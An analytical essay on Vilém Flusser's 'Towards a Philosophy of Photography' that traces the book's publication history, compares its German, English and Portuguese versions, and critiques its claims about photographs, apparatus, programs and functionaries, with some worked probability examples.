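# Vilém Flusser's "Towards a Philosophy of Photography" and the camera as apparatus

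## The book, its author and its different texts

*Towards a Philosophy of Photography* is a book of about sixty pages by the Czech-born Brazilian philosopher Vilém Flusser (1920–1991), first published in German in 1983 as *Für eine Philosophie der Fotografie*. Flusser treats the camera as the simplest example of what he calls an apparatus, a device that simulates thinking according to a program, and asks what becomes of the people who use such devices. He also counts bureaucracies and computers as apparatus, so much of the book is about subjects other than photography, and he names no photographers in it.

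Flusser grew up in Prague in a family of Jewish intellectuals and had just begun to study philosophy when he fled to London in 1939 with Edith Barth, whom he later married. They went on to Brazil in 1940. The Nazis killed his parents, sister and grandparents. He spent some thirty years in Brazil, where he taught philosophy and communication theory in São Paulo, then returned to Europe in 1972 and eventually settled in the south of France. He died in a car accident near the Czech–German border. In *Between Benjamin and McLuhan*, Sjoukje van der Meulen (2010) connects Flusser's escape from a totalitarian state with his main worry in *Towards a Philosophy of Photography*, that people will turn into clerks of the systems they operate, because the experience gave him reason to watch for new forms of totalitarianism.

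Flusser came to work in four languages (German, Portuguese, English and French) and to have mixed feelings about German. In a letter of January 1983 he called it "my mother and my murderer". He had long hesitated to publish in it.

Andreas Müller-Pohle, a photographer who ran the magazine and publishing house European Photography in Göttingen, persuaded Flusser to write the book. They met in February 1981 at a symposium near Düsseldorf, where Flusser gave a talk on how to decipher photographs, and Müller-Pohle suggested that he turn his essays on the subject into a book. Marc Lenot's *Für eine Philosophy of Caixa Preta* uses the letters in the Flusser Archive to reconstruct what followed. Flusser cared more about video at the time, but he had been thinking about cameras for at least a decade, and an unpublished text of 1970 already treats the camera as an apparatus. The two men agreed on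 the book at the Arles photography festival in July 1982. In September Flusser promised fifty pages within two months. He delivered the manuscript on 11 December, Müller-Pohle sent back corrections in January, and the book came out in May 1983.

Müller-Pohle later gave a neater account that the letters do not support. In a memorial piece quoted by van der Meulen, he remembered Flusser proposing nine chapters and sixty pages straight away, and finishing in exactly nine months. According to the letters, the manuscript came twenty-two months after their first meeting and five months after Arles, and the printed book ten months after Arles. Five months is quick, but Flusser was largely condensing lectures and courses he had already given in France and Germany, as he explained in the preface to the Brazilian edition.

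The book has no notes or bibliography. In an introductory note to the 1984 English text, *Towards A Philosophy of Photography*, Flusser explains that he left out quotations from earlier works to keep the essay hypothetical. Van der Meulen cites another reason, Flusser's professed aversion to everything academic. Flusser mentions Descartes and the Frankfurt School without giving a title or page, and one sentence consists only of Kafka's name. Van der Meulen has to infer the other sources from Flusser's letters and the books in his travelling library.

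Flusser put a lexicon of 47 terms where a bibliography might go. He offers the definitions as working hypotheses for anyone who wants to take the argument further, and doesn't claim that they are generally valid. A first version, with fifteen terms, appears in his notes for a meeting at Albi on 3 December 1982, eight days before he delivered the manuscript.

### A borrowed vocabulary

Many of Flusser's terms come from information theory and from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Flusser changes the meanings of several terms, so it helps to know the original ones.

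Flusser's most important term is information, which he defines in the lexicon of 1984 as "an improbable configuration". Claude Shannon had given this idea an exact form in 1948, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. By Shannon's measure, an outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. Each face of a fair die has a probability of 1/6, so a throw carries log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A throw of a die with a six on every side carries none, because the result is certain. Flusser uses no formulas and explains the idea with apples and shoes. An apple on a plate looks very much like an apple on a tree, so whoever picked it has informed it very little. An animal's skin is very unlikely to become a shoe, so a shoe is a highly informed object.

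Redundancy is the opposite of information. In Shannon's theory it is the share of a source's capacity lost to predictability. If a die is loaded so that one face comes up half the time and each of the other five a tenth of the time, the average information per throw drops from 2.58 to about 2.16 bits, a redundancy of about 16 per cent. Flusser defines redundancy more loosely, as repeated information and therefore whatever is probable. He points out that people who get a new newspaper every morning and new posters every week have come to expect change, so they learn nothing from it, and the same newspaper every day would startle them. Information in this sense depends on what the receiver expects, so a picture that nobody has taken before may still be redundant.

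Entropy is the term most likely to confuse a reader who knows Shannon. For Shannon, the entropy of a source is the average information it yields, so more entropy means more information. Flusser takes the word from thermodynamics and uses it to mean "the tendency towards increasingly probable configurations", by which things run down and lose their form. In this sense entropy destroys information, and culture is the human effort to make and store information to counter that loss. Wiener had already treated information and entropy as opposites in this way.

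Throughout the book, Flusser uses two further terms that have no entry in the lexicon. Feedback is the return of a system's output to its input so that the system can correct itself, as a thermostat does. His usual example is the photographic industry, which uses its customers' behaviour to work out how to build the next camera. A black box is a device whose input and output someone can control without knowing what happens inside, as most camera owners do with their cameras.

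Sociologists used the phrase "post-industrial society" for an economy in which services have overtaken manufacturing. Flusser defines it as a society "where most people are occupied in the tertiary sector", which is close to common usage, but he then defines the tertiary sector as the place where information is produced. This definition fits bus drivers and hairdressers poorly, since they provide services rather than information. It also makes the claim that information has replaced work at the centre of society look better established than it is, because the claim is partly true by definition.

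In van der Meulen's view, Flusser turns this vocabulary against Shannon. Shannon's measure does not depend on what a message is about, whereas van der Meulen's Flusser adds quality to quantity by setting aside most snapshots and keeping the word "photograph" for pictures that contribute something to cultural knowledge. This fairly describes how Flusser uses the word, but it fits his definition less well, because improbability is still a quantity. By that measure, a frame of television static scores higher than almost any photograph, because each particular arrangement of dots is extremely unlikely. Flusser would presumably not call static informative. If so, he needs a further standard to pick out the improbable pictures that matter, and the lexicon does not supply one.

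### Four texts by Flusser and one by a translator

Flusser habitually wrote the same work several times, translating himself from one language into another and revising as he went. He published four versions of this book, in German (1983), English (1984), Portuguese (1985) and German again (1989). The English text now on sale, Reaktion Books' *Towards a Philosophy of Photography*, is Anthony Mathews's 2000 translation of the 1989 German version, not the English version of 1984.

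Flusser wrote the 1984 English version himself, and Derek Bennett, a Swiss-American photographer and writer, revised it. Müller-Pohle first looked for an American publisher, approaching the critic A. D. Coleman and then Princeton University Press, but neither attempt succeeded and he published the book himself that spring. Most of its differences from the German are small corrections, which Lenot lists. For example, Flusser moves the invention of linear writing from the middle of the second millennium BC to its second half, and he replaces "Judaism" with "Zionism" in a list of words that carry a secret charge in news pictures from Lebanon. A more important change comes in the fourth chapter, where Flusser allows that a photographer may build a camera and so get to the point where cameras receive their programs. This passage is in neither the 1983 nor the 1989 German text.

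The Portuguese version goes much further. Maria Lília Leão, who had belonged to the circle of young people around Flusser in São Paulo, suggested a new title, *Filosofia da Caixa Preta* ("Philosophy of the Black Box"), and Flusser told her it was far better than the original. In a new preface, he says he wants to contribute to a dialogue about the apparatus and uses photography as a pretext. He had already written the same thing to a friend in July 1983, two months after the German edition came out, but readers of the German and English editions had read only that the essay was a contribution to a discussion of photography.

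Lenot has counted the changes, using a French translation as the common measure. Flusser cuts about 2,300 words of the German, or about 10 per cent, and adds about 1,450. Nearly two-thirds of the changes are in two chapters, on the apparatus and on what he calls the photographic universe. He moves the lexicon to the front and enlarges it to 52 terms, and the last chapter now argues for the "urgency" of a philosophy of photography rather than the need for one. He also replaces apples and scissors with bananas and machetes.

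Flusser carried almost none of this back into the German text. For the 1989 edition, he replaced 48 words at the end of the third chapter with two new paragraphs of 275 words. In them he stresses that people invented apparatus to simulate a process of thought, and that thinking in numbers has come to prevail over thinking in lines of text. He also brings in Descartes's division between the thinking thing and the extended thing, which he had already used in the eighth chapter. Apart from these paragraphs and some spelling changes, the text is the same as in 1983.

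An English reader therefore has to choose between the 1984 and 2000 texts. Only the 1984 text includes the self-built camera, but it lacks the added paragraphs found in the 2000 text. Five of the nine chapter titles also differ. The fifth chapter is "Photography" in 1984 and "The Photograph" in 2000; the German *Die Fotografie* can mean either. Mathews, or someone at Reaktion Books, evidently had the older English text, because the 2000 text follows it in calling the third chapter "The Apparatus" and in printing "Zionism". Flusser says that people who take snapshots feel blind when they do not have their camera with them, but the 2000 translation mistakenly leaves out the condition.

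The differences in phrasing are harder to notice and sometimes matter more. Two American writers on photography, Martha Schwendener in *Vilém Flusser's Theories of Photography and Technical Images* and David Levi Strauss (2020) in *Flusser's Belief*, quote Mathews often enough that we can compare his wording with the 1984 text.

| Subject | Flusser's English, 1984 | Mathews's translation, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
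| Freedom | "equals playing against the apparatus" | "Freedom is playing against the camera" |
| What is real | "the image as it comes about" | "only the photograph is real" |
| The faculty that produces culture | "spirit" | "mind" |
| How apparatus function | "unintentional, stupid and uncontrollable" | "unintentional, rigid, and uncontrollable" |
| A philosophy of photography | "the last form of revolution" | "the only form of revolution" |

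The first line of the table contains the book's best-known sentence. The 1984 version makes a claim about every apparatus, including offices and political parties, while the 2000 version sounds like advice to photographers. The difference probably comes from the German word *Apparat*, which can mean a device in general or, in everyday speech, a camera. In the second line, Flusser puts "real" in quotation marks in his own English version, which makes the statement much more guarded than the translation. Schwendener quotes the sentence about revolution in both forms within a few pages, and a reader could easily take them for two separate remarks.

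Neither English text contains what Flusser added in Portuguese. The Brazilian theorist Arlindo Machado has argued that the Portuguese should count as the final version and serve as the basis for all translations. Lenot agrees that it better reflects Flusser's later thinking, but thinks readers would lose too much of the German material that Flusser cut. He proposes an edition with the versions side by side. At the time of his 2020 survey, nobody had translated the Portuguese text.

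### Quick success, long neglect

The book did well in Germany from the start. The press reviewed it widely, and Müller-Pohle reprinted it in 1985 and 1988. In March 1989 he told Flusser that it was his most successful German title so far. The only sales statement in the archive records 83 copies for the first nine months of 1985, and Lenot distrusts its arithmetic. In Brazil, Leão and a group of Flusser's friends paid for the printing, and the 800 copies sold out in six months.

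The English edition of 1984 hardly sold outside a small circle. In a 2016 dissertation, Schwendener blamed poor availability, poor editing and misprints. Lenot found six misprints and judged that only one ("and" for "an") could mislead anybody. He attributes the poor sales to distribution, because the small German publisher had no way of getting books into American and British shops. The translation of 2000 had a London publisher and went through ten reprints by 2018, which partly supports him. But the first reprint came only in 2005. The translation was also smoother, and its readers had lived with computers and digital pictures for years, so better distribution does not fully explain its success.

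By Lenot's count, the book has been translated into 22 languages besides the three in which Flusser wrote it, in at least thirty editions. Lenot gives much of the credit to Müller-Pohle's nearly forty years of persistence. American photography theorists took little notice of the book. Schwendener reports that most German anthologies of photography theory include Flusser, while most American ones leave him out.

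Van der Meulen attributes Flusser's neglect to his refusal to cite anyone and, following Siegfried Zielinski, then director of the Flusser Archive, to the shortage of his books in English. That shortage explains little in the case of this book, which had been available in English for twenty-six years by then. Schwendener's explanation goes deeper. Besides biography, geography and language, she points to his American contacts in the 1970s, who worked in television and new media. Art historians, who studied photographs as aesthetic objects, had little to do with those people. When art historians did want theory, they looked to France. Schwendener notes that they welcomed Jean Baudrillard and Paul Virilio, who had similar concerns to Flusser's, so his subject matter was evidently no obstacle.

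Sean Cubitt made the strongest case for Flusser's importance in a 2004 review of four of his books for Leonardo Digital Reviews. In the passage that van der Meulen quotes, Cubitt asks readers to imagine that Walter Benjamin's essays of the 1930s had only just become available, or that Marshall McLuhan had died in obscurity and his work was now appearing in scraps. Calling Flusser neglected became almost routine. Mark Garrett Cooper begins *Vilém Flusser's Writings*, a review of another volume, by remarking that everyone who introduces Flusser to English speakers says he should be read more often, and Cooper agrees.

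Some of this is now out of date. In 2010 van der Meulen complained that Flusser's two follow-ups to this book, *Into the Universe of Technical Images* and *Does Writing Have a Future?*, had not been translated into English. The University of Minnesota Press published both in 2011, and several of his other works have followed. Jae Emerling gave Flusser a few pages in a 2012 survey of photography theory, which Schwendener notes as an exception. Levi Strauss gave him a whole chapter of *Photography and Belief* in 2020, and credits him with being the only one to see that photography was central to the coming changes in communication.

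These newer readers mostly know the book through Mathews's translation. Müller-Pohle told Lenot that Reaktion asked for a translation of the revised German, so the firm did not use the English version that Flusser had written himself. That version, the only book of his to appear in English during his lifetime, has been out of print for more than twenty years and survives mainly as an online scan.

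## Technical images and why a photograph is not a window

Flusser thinks most people are mistaken to look at a photograph as if through a window at whatever stood in front of the camera. He reaches this conclusion through a short history of civilisation in which people first make images, then linear texts, and finally technical images, his name for pictures that an apparatus produces, such as photographs, films and television.

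### From cave paintings to cameras

Somebody who paints a hunt on a cave wall reduces the four dimensions of space and time to the two of a surface, so that other people can picture the hunt. Their eyes wander over the painting and can return to the same animal again and again, so there is no fixed before and after, and each part gets its meaning from the other parts. Flusser calls life in a world of such recurring, mutually meaningful scenes "magic". In his example, someone who thinks historically believes that the sunrise causes the cock to crow, while to someone who thinks magically, sunrise means crowing and crowing means sunrise.

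People make images as maps of the world, but they can forget this and start to live by the images instead. Flusser calls this idolatry. He says that in the second millennium BC, some people fought it by tearing the elements out of images and arranging them in lines, which was the invention of linear writing. Reading in lines teaches people to think in causes and effects. For Flusser, history begins with this invention, because he defines history as the gradual explanation of images by texts.

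People in turn project texts onto the world without deciphering them, which Flusser calls textolatry. His examples are orthodox Christianity and Marxism. Scientific texts are also impossible to picture, as with the equations of relativity. By the nineteenth century, in his account, civilisation had split into fine art in museums, science for specialists, and cheap books and newspapers for everyone else. People invented photography to reunite these by making texts imaginable again, but it produced mass culture instead. Flusser calls the new age post-history because technical images are displacing the texts that had taught people to look for causes.

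A painting is one step away from the world, and a text is two. A photograph is three steps away because people built the camera by applying scientific texts.

This account is weak as history. Sumerian scribes were writing more than a thousand years before Flusser's date for the invention of writing, which fits the alphabet better, and many of their earliest tablets record goods rather than explain pictures. Flusser adds that the inventors of writing and of photography may not have been conscious of their purpose, so nothing they wrote could be evidence against his account. But his argument about photographs depends only on the last step, from texts to technical images.

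### The argument against the window

Flusser grants that a photograph seems to work like a fingerprint. The finger causes the print and is also what the print means, so there is apparently nothing to decipher. In the 1984 lexicon he calls this kind of sign a symptom, "a sign caused by its meaning". A symbol gets its meaning from a convention, which people may or may not be aware of. He thinks that photographs are symbols that people mistake for symptoms. The argument goes roughly like this:

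1. People make cameras and film by applying scientific theories, mainly of optics and chemistry.
2. Light from the scene therefore goes through a coding process on its way to the picture, and viewers miss this because it happens inside a black box.
3. The process can produce only what the theories provide for, such as black, white and "green".
4. The elements of a photograph therefore mean concepts in those theories, and mean the world only very indirectly.
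5. So a photograph is not a window, and its apparent objectivity is a delusion.

Flusser's first case is black and white. Black is the total absence of light and white is its total presence. Neither occurs in the visible world. Both are ideal limits in optical theory, and a black-and-white photograph is an image of that theory. Flusser compares the distinction to logic, which sorts statements into true and false, although he says no statement is totally either. He rather admires black-and-white pictures because their origin in theory is easy to see.

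Flusser argues that the green of a photographed lawn is an image of the concept "green" in some theory of chemistry. It is more coding steps removed from the real lawn than the grey of a black-and-white print is. He concludes that colour photographs are more abstract than black-and-white ones, and that they become more deceptive as their colours become more lifelike, because they hide their origin in theory.

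Flusser's first premise is weaker for film than for lenses. Photographers had been making pictures with silver salts for about a century before physicists developed a convincing theory in 1938 of how light leaves an image in them. The case of black and white has a different fault. Things differ in brightness, and a grey print records many of those differences, even if nothing is perfectly black or white.

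The main problem with the argument lies between its third and fourth steps. A thermometer is also a product of applied theory, with a conventional scale, yet its reading indicates the temperature of the room, not the laws of thermodynamics. In Flusser's terms, the reading is both a symptom and a symbol, and he gives no reason why a photograph could not be both.

### How good is a coded trace?

In *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, the philosophers Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin use a thermometer to explain what it means to carry information. A reading of 72°F carries information about a room because the room is much more likely to be at 72°F when the thermometer gives that reading than when it doesn't. If the room had been colder, the reading would have been lower. The same thermometer carries no information about a second room that also happens to be at 72°F, because a change in that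 room's temperature would not affect the reading.

The photographed lawn passes this test, because the colour print would have been brown if a drought had turned the grass brown. The number of coding steps matters little as long as differences in the scene produce differences in the picture. By this standard Flusser ranks his two prints in the wrong order, since a green lawn and a brown one may appear as the same grey in black and white but as different colours on colour film. In the 1984 text, Flusser allows for "an indirect and roundabout connection" between the two greens, which is enough for the photograph to serve as evidence.

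Cohen and Meskin use the word "information" differently from Flusser. An ordinary passport photograph is redundant in Flusser's sense, but a border guard can still learn a good deal from it.

Two well-known accounts of photography from the same years start from this causal link, though neither is a reply to Flusser. One is *Camera Lucida* (1980), in which the French critic Roland Barthes reflects on photographs of his mother. According to *Roland Barthes' Camera*, an essay on the website viz., he wrote the book shortly after her death and found that he could never deny that the thing in a photograph had been there. He named this essence of photography "That-has-been". He also noticed the habit that worries Flusser, writing that a photograph is always invisible because "it is not it that we see". Flusser treats this as a kind of illiteracy, whereas Barthes takes it to be part of what a photograph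 is.

In a 1961 essay that van der Meulen discusses, Barthes identified two messages in every news photograph, a likeness without a code and a treatment or style with one. Flusser in effect denies that any message lacks a code. He may be right, but the lawn example shows that a coded likeness can still be dependable.

The American philosopher Kendall Walton makes the boldest claim that photographs are windows in *Transparent Pictures* (1984). He holds that we literally see our dead relatives when we look at photographs of them, much as we see distant things through a telescope. If an ancestor had smiled, her photograph would have shown a smile whatever the photographer believed, whereas a painter who wrongly thought she was smiling would have painted a smile. This explains the difference between photography and painting better than Flusser's claim that the painter codes "in the head" (the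 1984 text) and the camera in a black box. Engineers did decide how the film would respond to light, but they did so before anyone photographed this ancestor.

The philosopher Edwin Martin objected that footprints and seismograms are produced just as mechanically as photographs, yet we don't see their causes through them. Walton takes up the objection in *Looking Again through Photographs*. Cohen and Meskin have another reason for denying that a photograph is a window. They argue that we see a thing only through a process that carries information about where it is in relation to us. The image in a mirror changes when the object moves relative to the viewer, but a photograph of your grandmother stays the same as you carry it across the room, so it shows what she looked like but not where she is. Vivian Mizrahi's *Seeing Through Photographs* (2021) defends Walton by arguing that photographs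 have all the essential properties of transparent materials.

If Walton's critics are right, then Flusser is right that a photograph is not a window. But his conclusion about objectivity does not follow, because something can be useful evidence without being a window, as a footprint is for a detective.

A narrower version of Flusser's claim is defensible. Somebody has to choose which differences in the world will show up in the picture, and viewers seldom ask about the choice. Early films hardly responded to red light, so red lips came out almost black, and a viewer who knew nothing about the film would have misjudged how dark they were. Cohen and Meskin trace our trust in photographs to background beliefs about what sort of picture a photograph is. These beliefs have a history and could have been different. In the right setting, bird-watchers trust drawings of birds in the same way.

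Schwendener notes that Flusser is free of the fidelity to realism that "haunted" Barthes. But this freedom is also a drawback, because Flusser wants people to think about the causes of wars, and to do that they need to know, among other things, whether the tanks in a photograph were really there.

### The moon landing in four places

Flusser argues that what a photograph means to viewers depends on the channel through which they receive it, so even a perfectly reliable likeness would not settle its meaning. Scientific journals and news magazines present photographs as statements of fact, posters present them as demands, and galleries present them as art. He admits that this division is artificial, since every scientific picture also has political and aesthetic aspects, but says the channels impose it anyway.

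In Flusser's example, a photograph of a moon landing has a scientific meaning in an astronomy magazine, then takes on a political one when it moves to an American consulate, a commercial one in a cigarette advertisement and an artistic one in a gallery. Photographers know that the channel affects the meaning and usually work with one in mind, partly because it pays them. The public has little say in this process. Flusser groups the distribution of photographs with radio, as a way of sending messages into empty space. He concedes that people can draw moustaches on a poster, but nobody distributes posters for that purpose.

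Flusser's moon-landing example is a good one, but it is the only evidence he offers, and it does not show that the channel determines a photograph's "ultimate meaning", as the 1984 text claims. The photograph shows a moon landing in all four places, which is presumably why the consulate and the cigarette company wanted it rather than a picture of something else. Researchers could measure how much the channel adds by showing one photograph to similar groups of people as news, as advertising and as art, and asking each group what it means.

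### Lebanon and the God of Cavities

Flusser wrote the book in the months after Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982, and his main example of how pictures affect people is a newspaper photograph of the war. In it the tanks are evil and the children good, burning Beirut is hell, and the doctors in white are angels. Readers see how these elements relate, as they would in a cave painting, but not what led to the war or what will come of it. The article beside the picture may explain the causes, but Flusser says people interpret it through the picture, if they read it at all.

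Flusser thinks newspaper readers only perform a ritual when they cut out a photograph of the war, send it to friends, write a commentary on it or crumple it up in outrage. Being able to do these things gives them the impression of having responded to the war, whereas television viewers know that they can only watch.

His other example is a poster of a toothbrush. The poster calls up a hidden power, "cavities", and we buy the brush and use it as a sacrifice to what the 1984 text calls the "God of Cavities". We could look up tooth decay in an encyclopaedia, but Flusser is sure we would buy the brush whatever we read there. He thinks we know that a toothbrush is not sacred, so we are not naive, but we suppress the knowledge because we could not otherwise go on functioning. He calls this bad faith.

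Flusser's toothbrush example is an odd choice, because brushing does help to prevent cavities. Someone who buys a toothbrush on good dental advice and someone who buys one to appease a god make the same purchase, so we could tell them apart only if the advice changed. If dentists announced that brushing was useless and people kept buying toothbrushes because of the poster, Flusser would have some evidence. To test his Lebanon example, a researcher could give some readers the article with the photograph and others the article alone, then ask both groups what caused the war. Flusser's account predicts that readers who saw the photograph would say less about causes.

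Flusser would also have to say beforehand what a non-ritual response would look like. At present he counts even a written commentary as a ritual, and he dismisses readers who can explain the causes by accusing them of bad faith, so nothing anyone did could count as evidence against him.

Flusser's strongest claim, that the dominance of images over texts makes historical action impossible, already looked doubtful when he was writing. In September 1982, a huge crowd of Israelis protested in Tel Aviv after reports and pictures of the massacre at the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut. An official inquiry followed, and Ariel Sharon lost his post as defence minister. It is hard to say how much the pictures contributed, but they evidently did not prevent people from acting.

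### Benjamin's aura and Flusser's magic

Schwendener thinks the word "magic" may be one of Flusser's greatest contributions to photography theory, which had more or less banned the word. Van der Meulen reads it as an answer to Walter Benjamin's 1936 essay "The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction", which argued that reproduction destroys a work's aura, the authority it has as a unique object. Flusser never mentions aura in the book, but van der Meulen takes him to be saying that the magic of images has survived reproduction in another form. The old rituals followed myths, which people attributed to a god outside society, whereas the new ones follow programs written by functionaries inside it. The new magic changes our concepts of the world instead of being meant to change the world itself, as the old magic was.

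The two men disagree less than this suggests, because Flusser also thinks the idea of an original hardly applies to photographs. He compares them to leaflets and remarks that if the wind tears up a poster, the agency can produce another. Flusser's magic can survive the loss of aura because it belongs to a surface that anyone can reprint, while aura belongs to a unique object.

Benjamin and Flusser disagree about ritual. Benjamin thought reproduction freed art from ritual and opened it to politics, which could mean democratic film or the manipulation of the masses. Flusser thinks ritual has come back without the unique object. If he is right, many people obey a toothbrush poster even though nobody reveres it. Van der Meulen attributes much of the difference to timing. Photography was still a new invention for Benjamin, whereas Flusser looked back at it from the age of the computer and took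 the idea of a program from computing.

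## Apparatus, program and functionary

Flusser wants a new category for the camera because he thinks the old ones, tool and machine, come from a world in which most people worked on things. He begins with the Latin verbs *apparare* and *praeparare*. Both mean "to make ready", but he takes their prefixes to imply that a preparation waits patiently, while an apparatus makes itself ready to pounce. In the 1984 text, the camera is "on the lurk" for pictures. In Mathews's translation, which Schwendener quotes, it "sharpens its teeth". Flusser admits that etymology can't settle the definition, so he turns to what people do with their devices.

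### Needles, looms and cameras

For Flusser, a tool imitates and extends a part of the body, as a hammer does the fist, an arrow the finger and a hoe the toe. A machine is a tool built with the help of a scientific theory. In Flusser's terms, the person used to be the constant and the tool the variable, so a cobbler who broke a needle replaced the needle. The Industrial Revolution swapped them, and a mill owner who lost a worker replaced the worker. Machines also cost so much that few people could own one, which split society into capitalists and proletarians.

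The camera fits this scheme only loosely. Its makers relied on optics, and somebody profits from it, but photographers don't take things out of nature and reshape them, which is what Flusser means by work. They produce symbols, as painters and accountants did long before. An apparatus is a device for producing symbols, and its purpose is "to change the meaning of the world" (the 1984 text) rather than the world itself. Photographer and camera form a single unit, so neither is the constant or the variable. The camera automates what a painter does with a brush, which leaves the photographer free to play with the settings. Flusser considers this automation the essential feature of every apparatus.

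Whether something produces symbols automatically is a workable test for an apparatus. It excludes the pencil, which automates nothing, and the washing machine, which produces no symbols. But it includes the Jacquard loom of 1804, which used punched cards to weave patterns and pictures decades before photography. Flusser could reply that nobody needed a scientific theory to build the loom. Still, Charles Babbage adopted its cards when he designed a general-purpose calculating engine, so the loom has a better claim than the camera to be what Flusser calls the ancestor of all apparatus.

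In *The Camera That Ate Itself*, Matthew Fuller finds in Flusser's talk of play the old promise of a leisure society, which he calls "less of a theory than a sub-urban myth". The criticism fits the 1983 book, in which people freed from work spend their time feeding apparatus, less well than its 1985 sequel, where, as Levi Strauss describes it, robots do all the work and people spend their lives in play and celebration.

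### Chess and the number of possible photographs

The 1984 lexicon defines a program as "a game of combinations with clear and distinct elements". Flusser's model is chess, where the rules make the game and the wood of the pieces doesn't matter. Similarly, he says, someone who buys a camera pays mainly for its program and only secondarily for metal and glass. Photographers look for pictures that the camera could take but hasn't yet, much as chess players look for untried moves. Flusser calls these virtualities, and he thinks the world in front of the lens is only a pretext for realising them. Unlike chess players, photographers play against their toy, the camera.

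The game would soon be over if anyone could use up the program, so a good camera must offer more pictures than all photographers together could take. Flusser describes the total as "large, but not infinite". How large it is depends on what we count. Both van der Meulen and Toister (2020) start from a technical sense of "program", meaning everything a user can set the apparatus to do. Flusser gives no figures, but in an invented example, a camera with twelve shutter speeds, eight apertures and five focusing distances has 12 × 8 × 5 = 480 combinations of settings. At one picture a minute, a photographer could use them all in eight hours.

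The British artist John Hilliard did something like this in *A Camera Recording Its Own Condition (7 apertures, 10 speeds, 2 mirrors)*, which shows a camera photographing its own reflection at all seventy combinations of aperture and shutter speed. *The Camera That Ate Itself* takes Hilliard's work as its starting point.

We could also count the possible pictures. A digital camera with a million pixels, each recording one of 256 shades of grey, can produce 256^1,000,000 different files, or about 10^2,408,240. This number is finite too, but nobody could exhaust it. A billion such cameras, each taking a billion pictures a second since the Big Bang, would have produced fewer than 10^36 pictures.

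Neither count suits Flusser's argument. The 480 settings are too few, because one person could try them all in a day. The possible files are so many that removing a trillion of them would make no noticeable difference, so using up the program stops being a meaningful aim. Nearly all of the files would also look like static.

The two counts also reveal a problem with Flusser's claim, in the eighth chapter, that each photograph corresponds to exactly one point in the program and each point to one photograph. The claim is false if the points are settings, because the same setting can photograph a cat or a cathedral. If the points are files, it is true by definition, but then the settings don't determine which file the camera produces. Most of the difference between files comes from the light of the scene, so the world is more than a pretext.

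### Clerks and holidaymakers

A functionary is a person who plays with an apparatus and acts as a function of it. Photographers control the camera only from the outside, because it is a black box to them, and Flusser says that not knowing how it works inside puts them in its power. The 1984 text describes functionaries as "people who dominate a game for which they cannot be competent", and follows this with a sentence consisting only of Kafka's name.

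Van der Meulen explains that the German word *Funktionär* means an official who carries out orders, and notes that Müller-Pohle called Flusser's functionary an apparatchik. Lenot traces the concept of the apparatus to "Do Funcionário" ("On the Functionary"), an essay that Flusser published in a São Paulo newspaper in 1965. Flusser evidently started with the official and later used the camera as an illustration.

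This may be why the idea suits offices better. A clerk who has to refuse a reasonable request because the form has no box for it really is controlled by a system that he operates but doesn't understand. Ignorance alone doesn't have this effect, since nobody thinks a piano controls the many pianists who couldn't explain how its action works.

Flusser also argues that the camera limits what photographers can intend. Someone may want to photograph a subject from below, catching it like a flash of lightning, but has to do so with the available speeds and distances. Political and artistic aims have to be expressed through the same settings. Flusser calls this "a programmed freedom" in the 1984 text. Photographers can only do what their cameras allow, just as poets can only use the words they have. But a limit on how people carry out an intention need not change the intention, and Flusser gives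 no example of a camera changing what a photographer wanted.

Flusser describes the camera as a complicated device that anyone can use to take snapshots, unlike chess, which is simple in structure but hard to play well. Amateurs, he says, enjoy the camera's complexity without trying to understand it, and they buy ever more automatic models. He compares camera clubs to opium dens. He says the amateur eventually becomes, in the words of the 1984 text, the camera's "extended automatic shutter release", and that an album of a trip to Italy records only where the camera was and what it did there.

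Many holiday albums look alike, but much of the sameness probably comes from convention, since tourists were collecting views of the same Italian monuments before they had cameras. People with the same camera also photograph different children and friends, and an album that recorded only the camera's functions would interest a stranger as much as the family.

Flusser also uses "functionary" in two senses. In the third chapter, every photographer is a functionary, even the most inventive. Schwendener points out that the lexicon distinguishes the functionary from the photographer, who tries to get information that the program does not contain. Levi Strauss follows this narrower sense when he writes that most people who take photographs are simply functionaries. Flusser needs to keep the two senses apart. The wider sense describes a position that nearly everyone with an office job occupies.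 The narrower sense criticises how people behave in that position, and whether it applies to someone has to be shown case by case.

### Thinking with dice

The 1984 lexicon defines an apparatus as "a toy which simulates thought". Flusser means thought as Descartes modeled it, not as psychologists study it. In that model, thinking consists of combining clear and distinct concepts like beads on an abacus. Descartes's difficulty was that separate concepts leave gaps between them, so they miss most of a continuous world. Flusser says apparatus avoid this difficulty because each deals only with its own universe, which consists of the combinations in its program. Within that universe an apparatus is all-knowing and all-powerful, which Flusser finds absurd.

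Flusser's description of an apparatus fits a computer better than a simple camera. On a camera with manual controls, the photographer does the combining and the camera simulates no thought. Flusser partly allows for this by saying that cameras are still relatively simple apparatus and that the choices move into the camera as they become automatic.

Flusser's example of symbols that combine without anyone thinking is the word processor. Writers play with the words of a language, and he says that a word processor could do the same by chance and would eventually produce what writers produce. He is right that chance would get there, but it would take far too long to replace a writer. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^18 possible strings of eighteen characters, the length of "to be or not to be". A device that tried a billion random strings a second would take about 1.8 billion years,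 on average, to produce that one. Flusser adds that other apparatus combine symbols that stand for movements, and so direct robots that take over people's work.

In the eighth chapter, Flusser defines a fully automatic program as a game of chance and compares it to dice. Nobody can predict a single throw, but every number must come up in the long run. He then says that if an atomic war is in the program of some apparatus, it will happen by accident, but will definitely happen at some point while the program exists.

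This is correct if every round is independent, the risk stays the same and the game never ends. If the risk per round is *p*, the probability of getting through *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the probability of avoiding war is about 37 per cent over a century and about 0.004 per cent over a thousand years.

But the risk can change from round to round. Suppose it is 1/4 in the first round and halves in each round after that. The probability that the event never happens is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/16)…, or about 58 per cent, even if the game goes on for ever. A falling risk doesn't always leave a chance of escaping for ever. If the risk goes 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and so on, the probability of having escaped so far goes 3/4, 3/5, 3/6 and approaches zero. When rounds are independent and each risk is below 1, the chance of escaping for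 ever is above zero only if the risks add up to a finite total. They add up to 1/2 in the first case, but their sum grows without limit in the second.

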